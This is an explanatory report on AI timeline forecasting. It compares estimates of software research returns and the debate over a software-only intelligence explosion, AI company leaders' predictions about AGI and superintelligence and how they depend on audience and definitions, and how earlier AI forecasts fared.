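Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast a field's software improved in the past with how fast its research effort grew. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists a new estimate alongside several published ones. The last column here shows the result of applying the formula above to each central estimate, again starting from four months.

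| Where the data come from | Central estimate of *r* | Range | Time for a 1,024-fold improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 14 months |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 23 months |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 25 months |
| Mainly the cost of running AI (Tadepalli's estimate) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 33 months |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Nearly 7 years |

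Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models is entirely above 1. The one central estimate below 1 comes from a paper co-written by Ege Erdil, one of the better-known skeptics of a software-only explosion.

Chan and colleagues use three estimates of *r* from a single source, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9, and calculate that progress would be ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half. But their averages imply that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume that it makes progress less than twice as fast, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. If progress were proportional to the number of researchers and *r* stayed the same, reaching ten times today's pace would take about two years.

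Tadepalli's figure shows how much these estimates depend on the choice of data. It is the yearly growth of AI's efficiency (0.92 on a logarithmic scale, or about 2.5-fold) divided by the yearly growth of research staff (0.86, or about 2.4-fold). The 0.92 pools estimates of 1.17, 0.99, 0.92 and 0.09 from four sources. A forecaster who relied on just one source could get an *r* anywhere from 0.1 to 1.4.

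The lowest estimate comes from a study that retrained old models with and without particular innovations. The study accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on the size of the training run contributed a factor of 2,700, and changes that would have helped at any size contributed the remaining factor of 2.6. If that is right, much of what people count as software progress happened because companies were buying more chips, and such progress would slow down on fixed hardware. But most estimates of *r* leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as better use of tools, and including them could raise *r*.

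Most of these models measure efficiency, so a doubling means twice as many AI researchers, not cleverer ones. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and points out that nobody has properly modelled an explosion of intelligence. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The standard formula implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which is hard to believe.

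Tadepalli therefore sets two conditions: the cost of running AI has to fall fast enough, and the share of research tasks AI can do has to grow fast enough. Falling costs alone would leave progress limited by the tasks humans still do, while a growing share alone would spread a fixed AI workforce over more and more tasks. The returns for the second condition are 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22, so the first condition is more likely to be the obstacle. Both conditions hold in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations.

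Tadepalli warns against quoting this as "a 49% chance of an intelligence explosion", because the share depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The model also leaves out two factors. Accounting for the computing power that experiments need would make an explosion less likely, while accounting for AI with better research judgement than any human would make one more likely. The data so far aren't enough to show whether the true value is above or below 1.

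### Computing power for experiments

If the supply of chips is fixed, adding automated researchers doesn't add computing power for testing their ideas. This limit would matter most if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, because an idea that helps a small model may do nothing for a big one. Suppose a convincing test takes 1% of the computing power of a full training run. A company that sets aside one training run's worth for tests can run 100 of them, whether it has a thousand researchers or twenty million. More efficient methods don't help, because the company uses the savings to train a larger model, and the tests have to grow with it. Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest that a software-only explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow this way, but they don't know whether experiments do.

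The reply is that researchers already use very small models to predict how large ones will behave, and that AI could get better at this and at choosing which experiments to run. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) considers two obstacles, expensive experiments and long training runs, and concludes that possible workarounds could still allow a runaway loop. This is a fair answer to the claim that an explosion is impossible, but much weaker support for the claim that one is likely, because nobody has tried the workarounds at anything like the necessary scale.

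Even a mild version of the problem lowers *r* substantially. In Greenblatt's formula, research labour has an exponent of only 0.55. Suppose labour and computing power for experiments grew equally fast over the period the historical estimates cover. Those estimates then attribute to researchers some progress that extra chips helped to produce, and holding the chips fixed multiplies *r* by 0.55. The language-model estimate falls from 1.89 to 1.04, and the others are all below 0.7. If computing power grew faster than staff, the correction would be larger. This is a rough calculation with one person's exponents, but of all the proposed reasons progress might slow, this one gives the most direct reason to doubt that *r* is above 1.

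### Data from other fields

The main doubt about the step from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is whether a SAR could get enough data in fields such as biology. It could be better than anyone at training models and still know little about how a new drug affects the liver, because nobody has done the trial. A model can make thousands of attempts at a mathematics or coding problem and have a computer check them, but feedback in biology is slower, noisier and more expensive. The internet won't fill the gap, since Chan and colleagues expect the supply of new text online to grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028.

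In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) answers with a study of training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data accounted for more of the improvement in models' initial training than better designs did. But the data had improved mainly because AI researchers had found better ways to filter text and generate synthetic examples, which takes no expertise in other fields. An automated AI researcher could presumably do the same. The study is good evidence that there is more to get out of existing text, but much weaker evidence about progress that depends on measurements nobody has made.

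Kokotajlo goes further, replying that AI's need for so much data is itself a research problem, and that it would "melt away relatively quickly" once AI research accelerated. The result would be AI that learns quickly from all kinds of experience, as people do. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, has described the same weakness as fundamental. In *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview with Patel, he said that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and that the field was moving from an age of scaling to an age of research. His view is a reason to doubt that larger versions of today's models will be enough. It doesn't by itself imply that superintelligence will arrive late, because an automated researcher would be looking for new research ideas. To reach that conclusion, a sceptic also has to argue that AI built with current methods couldn't find better ones.

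### Tasks with no clear score

AI improves fastest at work that a computer can mark. Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objects that choosing what to measure is most of the job. Turning a vague aim like "good judgement" into a score takes a lot of work, and a model trained on a poorly designed score learns to score well without achieving the aim.

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, argues that AI research has unusually good measures of progress, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Patel also thinks that AI's recent success in mathematics understates what it could do in AI research. Mathematicians mainly want to understand things, so a machine that works through conjectures gives them only part of what they want, whereas AI companies will use a training method that works even if nobody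 knows why.

Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented it two years earlier. If so, a tireless system good at combining known ideas might have found it sooner. Patel also quotes Toby Ord's objection that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either.

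This is a strong argument that AI will find many improvements to existing methods. It is less convincing about the SAR, which also needs the judgement that METR found models to be weak at. Even a clear score can take a lot of computing power to obtain. Finding out whether a new design predicts text better means training a model with it, so the shortage of computing power for experiments still applies.

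If some tasks stay with humans, how much they slow research depends on how far other work can make up for them. Suppose AI does 90% of research tasks instantly and at no cost, and the human researchers all move to the remaining 10%. If every task is needed in fixed proportions, research output can rise to at most 10 times what the humans would produce alone. In Tadepalli's central setting, where plenty of one kind of work partly compensates for a shortage of another, the limit is about 370 times. Tadepalli's range for this setting includes both cases.

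Tadepalli also estimates that each doubling of AI's time horizon lets it take over about 60% of the research work still left to humans. At that rate, the last tenth would shrink quickly. But the estimate comes from 96 METR tasks with fairly clear measures of success, so it may not apply to the tasks that worry the sceptics.

### Physical work and slow adoption

In *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*, Hastings-Woodhouse gives the case that intelligence isn't the main thing holding discovery back. People often make the same discovery independently at about the same time, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus, which suggests that discoveries depend partly on the right circumstances and not only on clever people. Research also involves running laboratories, managing people and collecting evidence, so even genius-level AIs in a data centre might soon have to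 wait for experiments to finish.

It is reasonable to expect cures and new materials to arrive later than the AI that designs them, because experiments, supply chains and regulation all take time. Chan and colleagues accept that, for these reasons, even superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much. But superintelligence is measured by performance on cognitive tasks, so a system could be superintelligent before it had built anything. Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center, thinks humans could have very little chance of competing with an AI trained entirely inside a data centre. Physical work would delay superintelligence only where thinking well about a subject requires hands-on experience of it, and there the obstacle would again be a shortage of data.

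Slow adoption affects the arrival date even less, since a company can use its own SAR immediately. Adoption matters more if software alone can't sustain the loop, because companies would then need many more chips and would have to pay for them by selling AI to businesses that may be slow to buy it.

### Where named experts stand

Kokotajlo and Erdil, who is now a researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed this with Patel (2026) in November 2026, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. In the introduction, Patel says that Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50% and that Erdil puts it at around 20%. In the conversation, Erdil said "maybe" 10–20% over the next three years, which is a little lower than Patel's figure for him and covers a longer period.

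| Person | Forecast | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Above 50% for an intelligence explosion before 2029 | AI will soon do all AI research, and progress will then probably accelerate a lot |
| Paul Christiano | About 1 in 3 for superintelligence within a year, if nobody slows development | AI is on course for a rapid intelligence explosion |
| Dwarkesh Patel | Superintelligence by 2030 | AI research is easy to check, like the mathematics that AI already does well |
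| Ege Erdil | 10–20% for an intelligence explosion within three years; median of 2040 for full automation | There is too little evidence that software alone can keep the loop going |
| Karthik Tadepalli | Superintelligence unlikely in 2027; no later date given | Faster AI research isn't evidence of progress in other fields |
| Dan Williams | No date; slower and more uneven than Kokotajlo or Christiano expects | Such a large and sudden change needs very strong evidence |
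| Ilya Sutskever | No date given here | Current models generalise much worse than people |

Erdil said the main disagreement with both Kokotajlo and Christiano was over a "software-only singularity", meaning a feedback loop that runs for many orders of magnitude on a fixed stock of chips and delivers about ten years of progress in six months. This disagreement could lead to very different forecasts even if they agreed about how good AI will be at research. Suppose, for illustration, that Erdil and Kokotajlo both gave a 75% chance that AI will be doing all AI research by the end of 2028. If Kokotajlo thought it 70% likely that this would set off a singularity, his overall probability of one happening this way would be 53%. If Erdil thought it only 25% likely, the overall probability would be 19%.

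Christiano's figure, from an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, is for AI "much better than humans at almost everything", and it applies only if companies don't slow down. Christiano recently joined OpenAI's board, though he was speaking as a private citizen. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he also wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they improve their security, which suggests that he isn't trying to promote OpenAI.

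The more cautious experts have also moved towards shorter timelines. In a 2025 interview with Patel, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu discussed AGI as about three decades away. Patel expected superintelligence to take most of a decade, then a few months later predicted it by 2030. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, accepts that AI is heading towards automated research and very capable systems, and disputes only the speed and scale. But more basic doubts remain. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* lists François Chollet among the critics who think diminishing returns or deeper constraints would prevent an intelligence explosion altogether.

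### Definitions, facts, mechanism and starting assumptions

Some of the spread in the table comes only from differences in definition. Patel defines superintelligence as AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, while Christiano defines it as AI much better than humans at almost everything. Erdil's 2040 date is for "full automation", a term Patel doesn't define, so it doesn't conflict with Kokotajlo's 2027. Forecasters could easily remove this part of the dispute by agreeing on a test in advance.

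Other disagreements are about measurable facts. AI companies know how they divide their spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making them report it. Tadepalli calculates that knowing exactly how fast AI is becoming more efficient would remove 45% of the model's uncertainty about an intelligence explosion, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%.

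Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mostly about what automated research would do once it existed. Past data can't settle this, because chips, staff and software all grew together. A company could learn something by giving a research team more and more AI help, holding the team's computing power for experiments fixed, and seeing whether its progress kept accelerating. Whether a SAR would lead quickly to TED-AI is harder to test before a SAR exists.

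People who agree on everything else can still disagree because they start from different assumptions. Williams begins from the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and the fastest transformation in human history is an extraordinary claim. A software explosion inside one company is less extraordinary, so it deserves a higher starting probability than the transformation that might follow. Suppose one person gives an explosion a 2% chance and another gives it 20%, and both then see evidence that is five times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't. The first should move to 9% and the second to 56%. To reach even odds from where they started, the first would need evidence that is 49 times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't, and the second would need evidence that is four times as likely.

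## What company leaders have said, and to whom

The heads of AI companies know more than outside forecasters do about unreleased models, but they rarely publish probabilities or explain how they arrived at a date. Most of their public statements about when a given level of AI will exist are a sentence or two in an essay, an interview or a submission to a government. "It could arrive by 2027" is a much weaker claim than "we expect it by 2027", but headline writers tend to shorten both to "predicts 2027".

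### OpenAI

In 2023, OpenAI published two timelines for superintelligence about six weeks apart. On 22 May, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in a post about governing superintelligence that within ten years (by 2033), AI systems could conceivably exceed experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. On 5 July, Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike announced a team to work out how to control superintelligent AI, which they said seemed far off but could arrive "this decade" (by 2030 at the latest). Neither post says superintelligence is likely, so someone who gave it a 10% chance could have agreed with both.

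Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was hardly more precise in his essay *The Intelligence Age* in September 2024. He wrote that superintelligence might come in "a few thousand days", though it might take longer. Two thousand days from then is March 2030, three thousand is December 2032 and four thousand is September 2035. He was confident that it would come eventually, but didn't say how confident he was in that range.

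Altman has been bolder about AGI. OpenAI has historically defined AGI as a system that works largely on its own and "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to an article copied on the Longterm Wiki. Fortune (2025) reported that in January 2025 Altman wrote on his blog that the company was confident it knew "how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". The same month, as rumours spread that OpenAI had already built AGI, he told fans to cut their expectations a hundredfold. He also told Bloomberg that AGI would "probably get developed" before Donald Trump's term ends in January 2029, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. These statements are consistent, because a company can know how to build something, not have built it yet, and expect to need up to four years.

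*The Gentle Singularity*, Altman's June 2025 essay, says that "the takeoff has started". The dates it gives are for smaller advances, with systems that work out new insights probably arriving in 2026 and robots that do real-world tasks possibly arriving in 2027.

That October OpenAI set itself deadlines. Altman said in a livestream that it wanted an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, described the automated researcher as a system that could carry out larger research projects on its own. A SAR has to beat a team of the best human researchers, so OpenAI could meet its 2028 goal without having one. Altman added that the company might totally fail. (In September 2026 it announced that it had reached the intern goal, by its own judgement.)

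In February 2026, Altman told an AI summit in New Delhi, where the audience included heads of government, that on the current trajectory the world might be only a couple of years away from early versions of true superintelligence. This is the nearest date he has given. The phrase "early versions" is broad enough that it might include an AI far better than every mathematician at mathematics but well behind most doctors at medicine.

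Altman's claims later in 2026 are about AGI and the singularity, and they are hard to reconcile. On a podcast released on 25 July, he said, "We're now, like, in the singularity," according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). A month later, *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (Heath, 2026), a TIME article based on interviews with OpenAI's leaders, reported that he expected the company to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year.

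Eight days later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to some business customers, and its president, Brockman, told reporters that AGI had arrived. "I think we're there," he said, but he left readers to decide for themselves. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) defines AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans, which also differs from the historical definition. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) quotes Brockman calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Declaring AGI no longer triggered anything in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, so Brockman could use the term loosely without legal consequences.

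Altman was more careful on 15 September. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he accepted the interviewer's definition, AI that outperforms humans at most economically viable work, which is close to the historical one. He then warned against getting "too hung up" on whether a model meets it exactly.

On 1 December, at a conference for Amazon's cloud customers in Las Vegas, Altman promised that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. He also predicted that AI would keep accelerating through 2027, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026). Five days later, on a podcast by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, he said that people in San Francisco were right that "we are on the eve of the singularity". Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman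 says the singularity is near*, describes the singularity as the point where AI-driven change becomes too fast for people to follow.

Altman said in July that we were in the singularity, and in December that we were on the eve of it. He probably hadn't become less optimistic. The word has no agreed threshold, as Sanders (2026) notes in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, so a speaker can say that the singularity has arrived and later say that it is still ahead. Sanders also reports that Altman set no date and said he couldn't make a confident prediction about 2029. In the Chinese transcript, 凤凰网's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜* (2026), Altman says it would be hard to find an expert who had expected at the start of the year what AI would be doing in mathematics by the end of it. He told Fortune that he himself hadn't expected AI to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize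 problems, so soon, even though OpenAI's own unreleased system solved it.

He also said on the podcast that AI companies need common limits on how fast and how far recursive self-improvement may go. If they agreed on such limits, the date of superintelligence would depend partly on those limits, and forecasters could no longer predict it by extrapolating today's trends.

### Anthropic

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, finds "AGI" imprecise and prefers "powerful AI". His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* defines this as AI that is "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", including biology, programming, mathematics and writing. It can use a computer as a remote worker would and spend days or weeks on a task without supervision. It also works roughly 10 to 100 times faster than a person, and the computers that trained it could run millions of copies,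 making "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In ability, powerful AI is close to TED-AI, although "most relevant fields" is narrower than virtually all cognitive tasks.

Amodei wrote in the essay that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. By January 2025 he was firmer, writing in a post about chip export controls that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was most likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027. At the World Economic Forum in Davos that month, he gave the same years for AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things", according to Gizmodo.

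In March 2025 Anthropic sent the White House its recommendations for a national AI plan. The company said in its announcement that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, and cited Amodei's essay. But Amodei had written only that powerful AI could arrive that soon, and had allowed that it might take much longer.

The Davos milestone is also easier than the one in the essay. Fewer than 1% of American adults are lawyers, so an AI could be better at legal work than 99% of Americans and still be worse than every practising lawyer. It would be far from the legal equivalent of a Nobel laureate. Amodei and Anthropic nevertheless gave almost the same dates for both milestones.

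In January, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that powerful AI could be only a year or two away or considerably further off. He suspected that it would arrive in much less than five years and be able to do most or all jobs, although it might take another one to five years to spread through white-collar work. By June he had added a condition, writing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that powerful AI is likely if AI's scaling laws continue "for only a year or two longer". These laws are regularities that predict how capability grows with computing power.

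That means mid-2027 to mid-2028 if the scaling laws hold. Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance they will, and who takes "likely" to mean 75%, would put the chance of powerful AI by mid-2028 at 60% (80% × 75%), plus a little for the chance that it arrives even if they don't.

In September Amodei called for a slowdown. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026) reports that he described the pace of progress as a warning sign. According to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026), he believed that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. That delay is about as long as the whole wait he had predicted in June. If other companies and governments follow his advice, his June date will probably be too early, but that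 won't be evidence that he was wrong about the technology.

### Google DeepMind

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has kept the same predicted date for roughly human-level AI for longer than any other leader of a big AI company. In a 2011 Q&A on the forum LessWrong, when DeepMind was about a year old, he gave such AI a 10% chance of existing by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, provided that no war or disaster interrupted progress. That December, he wrote on his blog that the single most likely year was 2025.

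Fourteen years later, in a Google DeepMind podcast, Legg still gave a 50% chance by 2028, but now for "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. He said "full AGI", which could match the most exceptional human minds, would come some years after that.

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, expects AGI somewhat later. In March 2025 he told journalists in London that it would start to emerge in five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. At Davos in January 2026, he said there was a 50% chance that a system with all human cognitive abilities would exist by the end of the decade. Amodei, on the same panel, said that his own date of 2026 or 2027 wouldn't be far off.

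Hassabis explained the difference by saying that code and mathematics are easy to check, while checking an answer in the natural sciences may require an experiment. He also thought AI still couldn't come up with the right questions. Critics raise the same doubts about a quick step from automated AI research to superintelligence. Hassabis shares these doubts even though he runs a leading AI company and would profit if they proved wrong.

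### Meta, Musk, Microsoft and two Chinese companies

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published a letter in July 2025 saying that superintelligence was "in sight". As evidence, he said Meta had begun to see glimpses of its AI systems improving themselves. He gave no date for superintelligence and no definition that anyone could test. On a podcast that September, he warned against building data centres as if superintelligence were five years away when it might be possible in three. That is a reason to build early even if three years is unlikely, so the remark is weak evidence of when he expects superintelligence.

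Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, uses the simplest milestones. In December 2024 he posted that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human by the end of 2025, and that the chance of it exceeding all humans combined by 2030 was about 100%. Gizmodo's summary changed "increasingly likely" to "will". At Davos in January 2026 he said that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and would be by 2027 at the latest. He said it would probably be smarter than all of humanity by 2030 or 2031. His date for AI surpassing any single human had slipped by a year or two, and his date for it surpassing all humans combined by at most a year.

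The position of Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, is harder to classify. In November 2025 he announced a Microsoft team to build what he calls "humanist superintelligence", and told Reuters that superintelligence in medicine was perhaps two or three years off. In February 2026 he told the *Financial Times* that AI would fully automate most of the tasks that people such as lawyers and accountants do at a computer within 12 to 18 months (by August 2027 at the latest). Gizmodo describes him as a non-believer who called the pursuit of superintelligence "absurd", but he seems to have used that word, also in November 2025, about research into whether AI is conscious.

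Robin Li, chief executive of the Chinese company Baidu, told a conference in Paris in May 2024 that AI as smart as a human was more than ten years away, and complained that progress was too slow. Eddie Wu, chief executive of Alibaba, another Chinese company, said in September 2025 that AGI was certain and only a step towards superintelligence, which he made the company's long-term aim. He gave no year for AGI or superintelligence.

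### The main claims together

| Speaker and date | Audience | Milestone | When | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, 2011 | Online forum | Roughly human-level AI | 2028 | 50%, without war or disaster |
| Sutskever and Leike, July 2023 | Company blog | Superintelligence | By 2030 | "Could" |
| Li, May 2024 | Technology conference | AI as smart as a human | After May 2034 | Flat statement |
| Altman, September 2024 | Personal blog | Superintelligence | "A few thousand days" | Possible, may take longer |
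| Amodei, October 2024 | Personal website | Powerful AI | As early as 2026 | "Could", may take much longer |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | US government | Powerful AI | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Expected |
| Zuckerberg, July 2025 | Open letter | Superintelligence | "In sight" | No date |
| Altman, October 2025 | Livestream | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | A goal that might fail |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | Davos | All human cognitive abilities | By the end of the decade | 50% |
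| Musk, January 2026 | Davos | AI smarter than any human | 2026, or 2027 at the latest | "Might" for 2026, certain for 2027 |
| Altman, February 2026 | Government leaders | Early superintelligence | About 2028 | "May", on the current trajectory |
| Suleyman, February 2026 | *Financial Times* | Most computer-based tasks automated | February to August 2027 | Flat statement |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Policymakers | Powerful AI | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 | Likely if scaling laws hold |
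| Altman, August 2026 | TIME | Internal system he would call AGI | End of 2026 | Expected |
| Altman, December 2026 | Investors' podcast | The singularity | "On the eve" | No date |

An outsider could judge afterwards whether the speaker was right for only a few of these milestones. Suleyman's is probably the best, because economists could list the tasks of lawyers and accountants and check how many AI was doing. Amodei's definition also has parts that can be checked, such as working speed and the ability to finish a task that takes weeks. "Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" is much vaguer, since prize-winners differ a great deal and there is no standard test of how smart they are. OpenAI's goal for March 2028 is fairly clear, but OpenAI will decide whether a project was large enough and whether the system did it alone.

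Altman's claim to TIME is nearly impossible to test because the system would be inside OpenAI and would count as AGI if he called it that. Even if he sincerely said on 31 December that OpenAI had AGI, outsiders would learn only how he uses the word.

Probabilities are just as scarce. Legg and Hassabis gave 50%, and Musk gave about 100% for 2030. The others used words like "could", "likely" and "expect", which readers interpret very differently. If the AI hadn't arrived by 2030, that would count against someone who had said 90% but not against someone who had said it "could".

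### When the definition moves instead of the date

Brockman's September 2026 announcement shows how much such a claim depends on the definition. An AI might be "generally smarter than humans" if it answers most questions better than most people. To meet OpenAI's historical definition, it would have to work autonomously and do most economically valuable work better than people. That November, OpenAI found that unaided agents failed more than half of its shorter research tasks. Agents could fail that often and still be generally smarter than humans, but the result makes it harder to claim that they meet the historical definition.

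Legg's forecast may have changed in the opposite way, with the year staying at 2028 but the milestone becoming more modest. If in 2011 he meant something like full AGI, his forecast for that is now several years later. If by "roughly human-level" he always meant the abilities of a typical person, his forecast hasn't changed. His 2011 answers are too brief to show which he meant.

Amodei's definition has been the most stable, which makes his dates easier to compare. In March 2025 Anthropic put powerful AI about 18 to 24 months away. Fifteen months later Amodei put it 12 to 24 months away, so the expected wait had shortened by a few months at most. The period Anthropic forecast in March 2025 had not yet ended in December 2026, but Amodei's later estimate already suggests a date after it.

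### Different audiences

Altman gave his nearest date for superintelligence to governments, and Anthropic did the same with its firmest date for powerful AI. The timing offers a more ordinary explanation than companies exaggerating when they want something from politicians. Altman spoke in New Delhi 17 months after his "few thousand days" essay, and AI had improved a lot in between. Amodei had already written "most likely" in public two months before Anthropic's submission. But Anthropic does seem to have left out a caveat because of its audience. An official who read only its announcement wouldn't have learned that its chief executive thought powerful AI might take much longer.

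Altman's appearances in December 2026 are a cleaner comparison, because they were five days apart and he is unlikely to have changed his mind in between. He told cloud customers in Las Vegas that the next models would be the smartest thing in the known universe, and told the podcast's listeners that he couldn't confidently predict 2029 and had reluctantly come to favour a limit. These views are compatible, but someone who heard only the Las Vegas speech would probably think he was surer about the future than he is.

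Gizmodo treats AGI and superintelligence as the same thing, and contrasts the leaders' dates with the views of a Forecasting Research Institute panel, which gave a scenario of rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance. In that scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer, writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and independently develops new cures for cancer. Hassabis could give AGI a 50% chance by 2030 and still agree with the panel's 23%, because a system with every human cognitive ability could appear in late 2030 and not yet have developed any cures.

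### Disagreements within companies

Altman and Brockman disagreed in public about whether AGI already existed, or at least about whether to say so. In late August Altman told TIME that he expected it by the end of the year, and in early September Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era". The model they were discussing, Astra, was already nearly finished when Altman spoke, so new evidence is unlikely to explain the difference. They probably agreed about what Astra could do but meant different things by "AGI".

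Google's leaders have a milder version of the same problem. At the company's developer conference in May 2025, an interviewer asked whether AGI would arrive before or after 2030. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, said before, and Hassabis said just after. Legg's estimate is 2028, so a journalist could attribute three different dates to Google. The three are within a few years of each other, which is a small spread compared with the disagreement among forecasters outside the companies.

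The split at Meta was about the technology itself. In the spring before Zuckerberg's letter, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told interviewers that making language models larger would not lead to human-level AI. LeCun thought AI would need a different design that learns how the physical world works, and he left at the end of 2025 to start a company to build it. Zuckerberg's phrase "in sight" was not Meta's considered scientific opinion, because the company's best-known scientist disagreed.

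Anthropic's leaders sound more united, but not all of its staff are as confident as Amodei. In January 2026, he suspected that AI capable of most or all jobs would arrive in much less than five years. But nearly half of the staff in Anthropic's August survey didn't expect AI to be able to handle 80% of their own work by 2030, so they are unlikely to expect a "country of geniuses" by 2028.

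## How earlier forecasts turned out

Researchers, forecasters and company leaders have made many shorter-range predictions about AI that can already be checked, unlike forecasts for 2035. The results show who has expected too much progress and who too little, at least over a year or two.

### Eighteen months of AI progress

In October 2026 Todd compared the previous 18 months of AI progress with what four groups had expected. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders had mostly been a little too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what the leaders said would happen in six months happened in six to 18 months.

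| What people forecast | Who | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest 80% time horizon | Median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
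| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | AI researchers | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd made the two benchmark forecasts as a member of the panel, and most other panellists expected even less. Todd also predicted that AI would score 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, a level it had nearly reached more than three years early.

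Forecasters may have underestimated time horizons because they assumed an older, slower rate of progress. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours by the end of the year and the median member of the public expected 3, but the Mythos preview passed 3 hours before the survey closed. The superforecasters' median implies that the horizon doubles about every seven months, which was METR's original estimate, but recent models had been improving about twice as fast. Todd predicted 6 hours, which implies a doubling about every four months and seems to be on track.

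Todd's earlier misses have a similar cause. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued. Todd also hadn't fully appreciated that on these benchmarks, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Suppose a score starts at 5% and doubles every six months. After 18 months it is 40%, but someone who saw it rise from 5% to 10% and expected five more points every six months would have predicted 20%.

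The six rows in the table aren't necessarily six separate mistakes, because one misjudged trend can produce many misses. If AI in general improves faster than people assumed, scores on nearly every benchmark will beat the forecasts, and revenue probably will too. The record is therefore good evidence that forecasters misjudged this period, but much weaker evidence that they always err in the same direction.

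Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024 AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers, and their median date for AI solving an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, 28 years before that date, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a success by the end of 2027, partly because Todd expected a larger gap between AI's ability to answer hard questions with known answers and its ability to have new ideas. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict such a success. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies' claims, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

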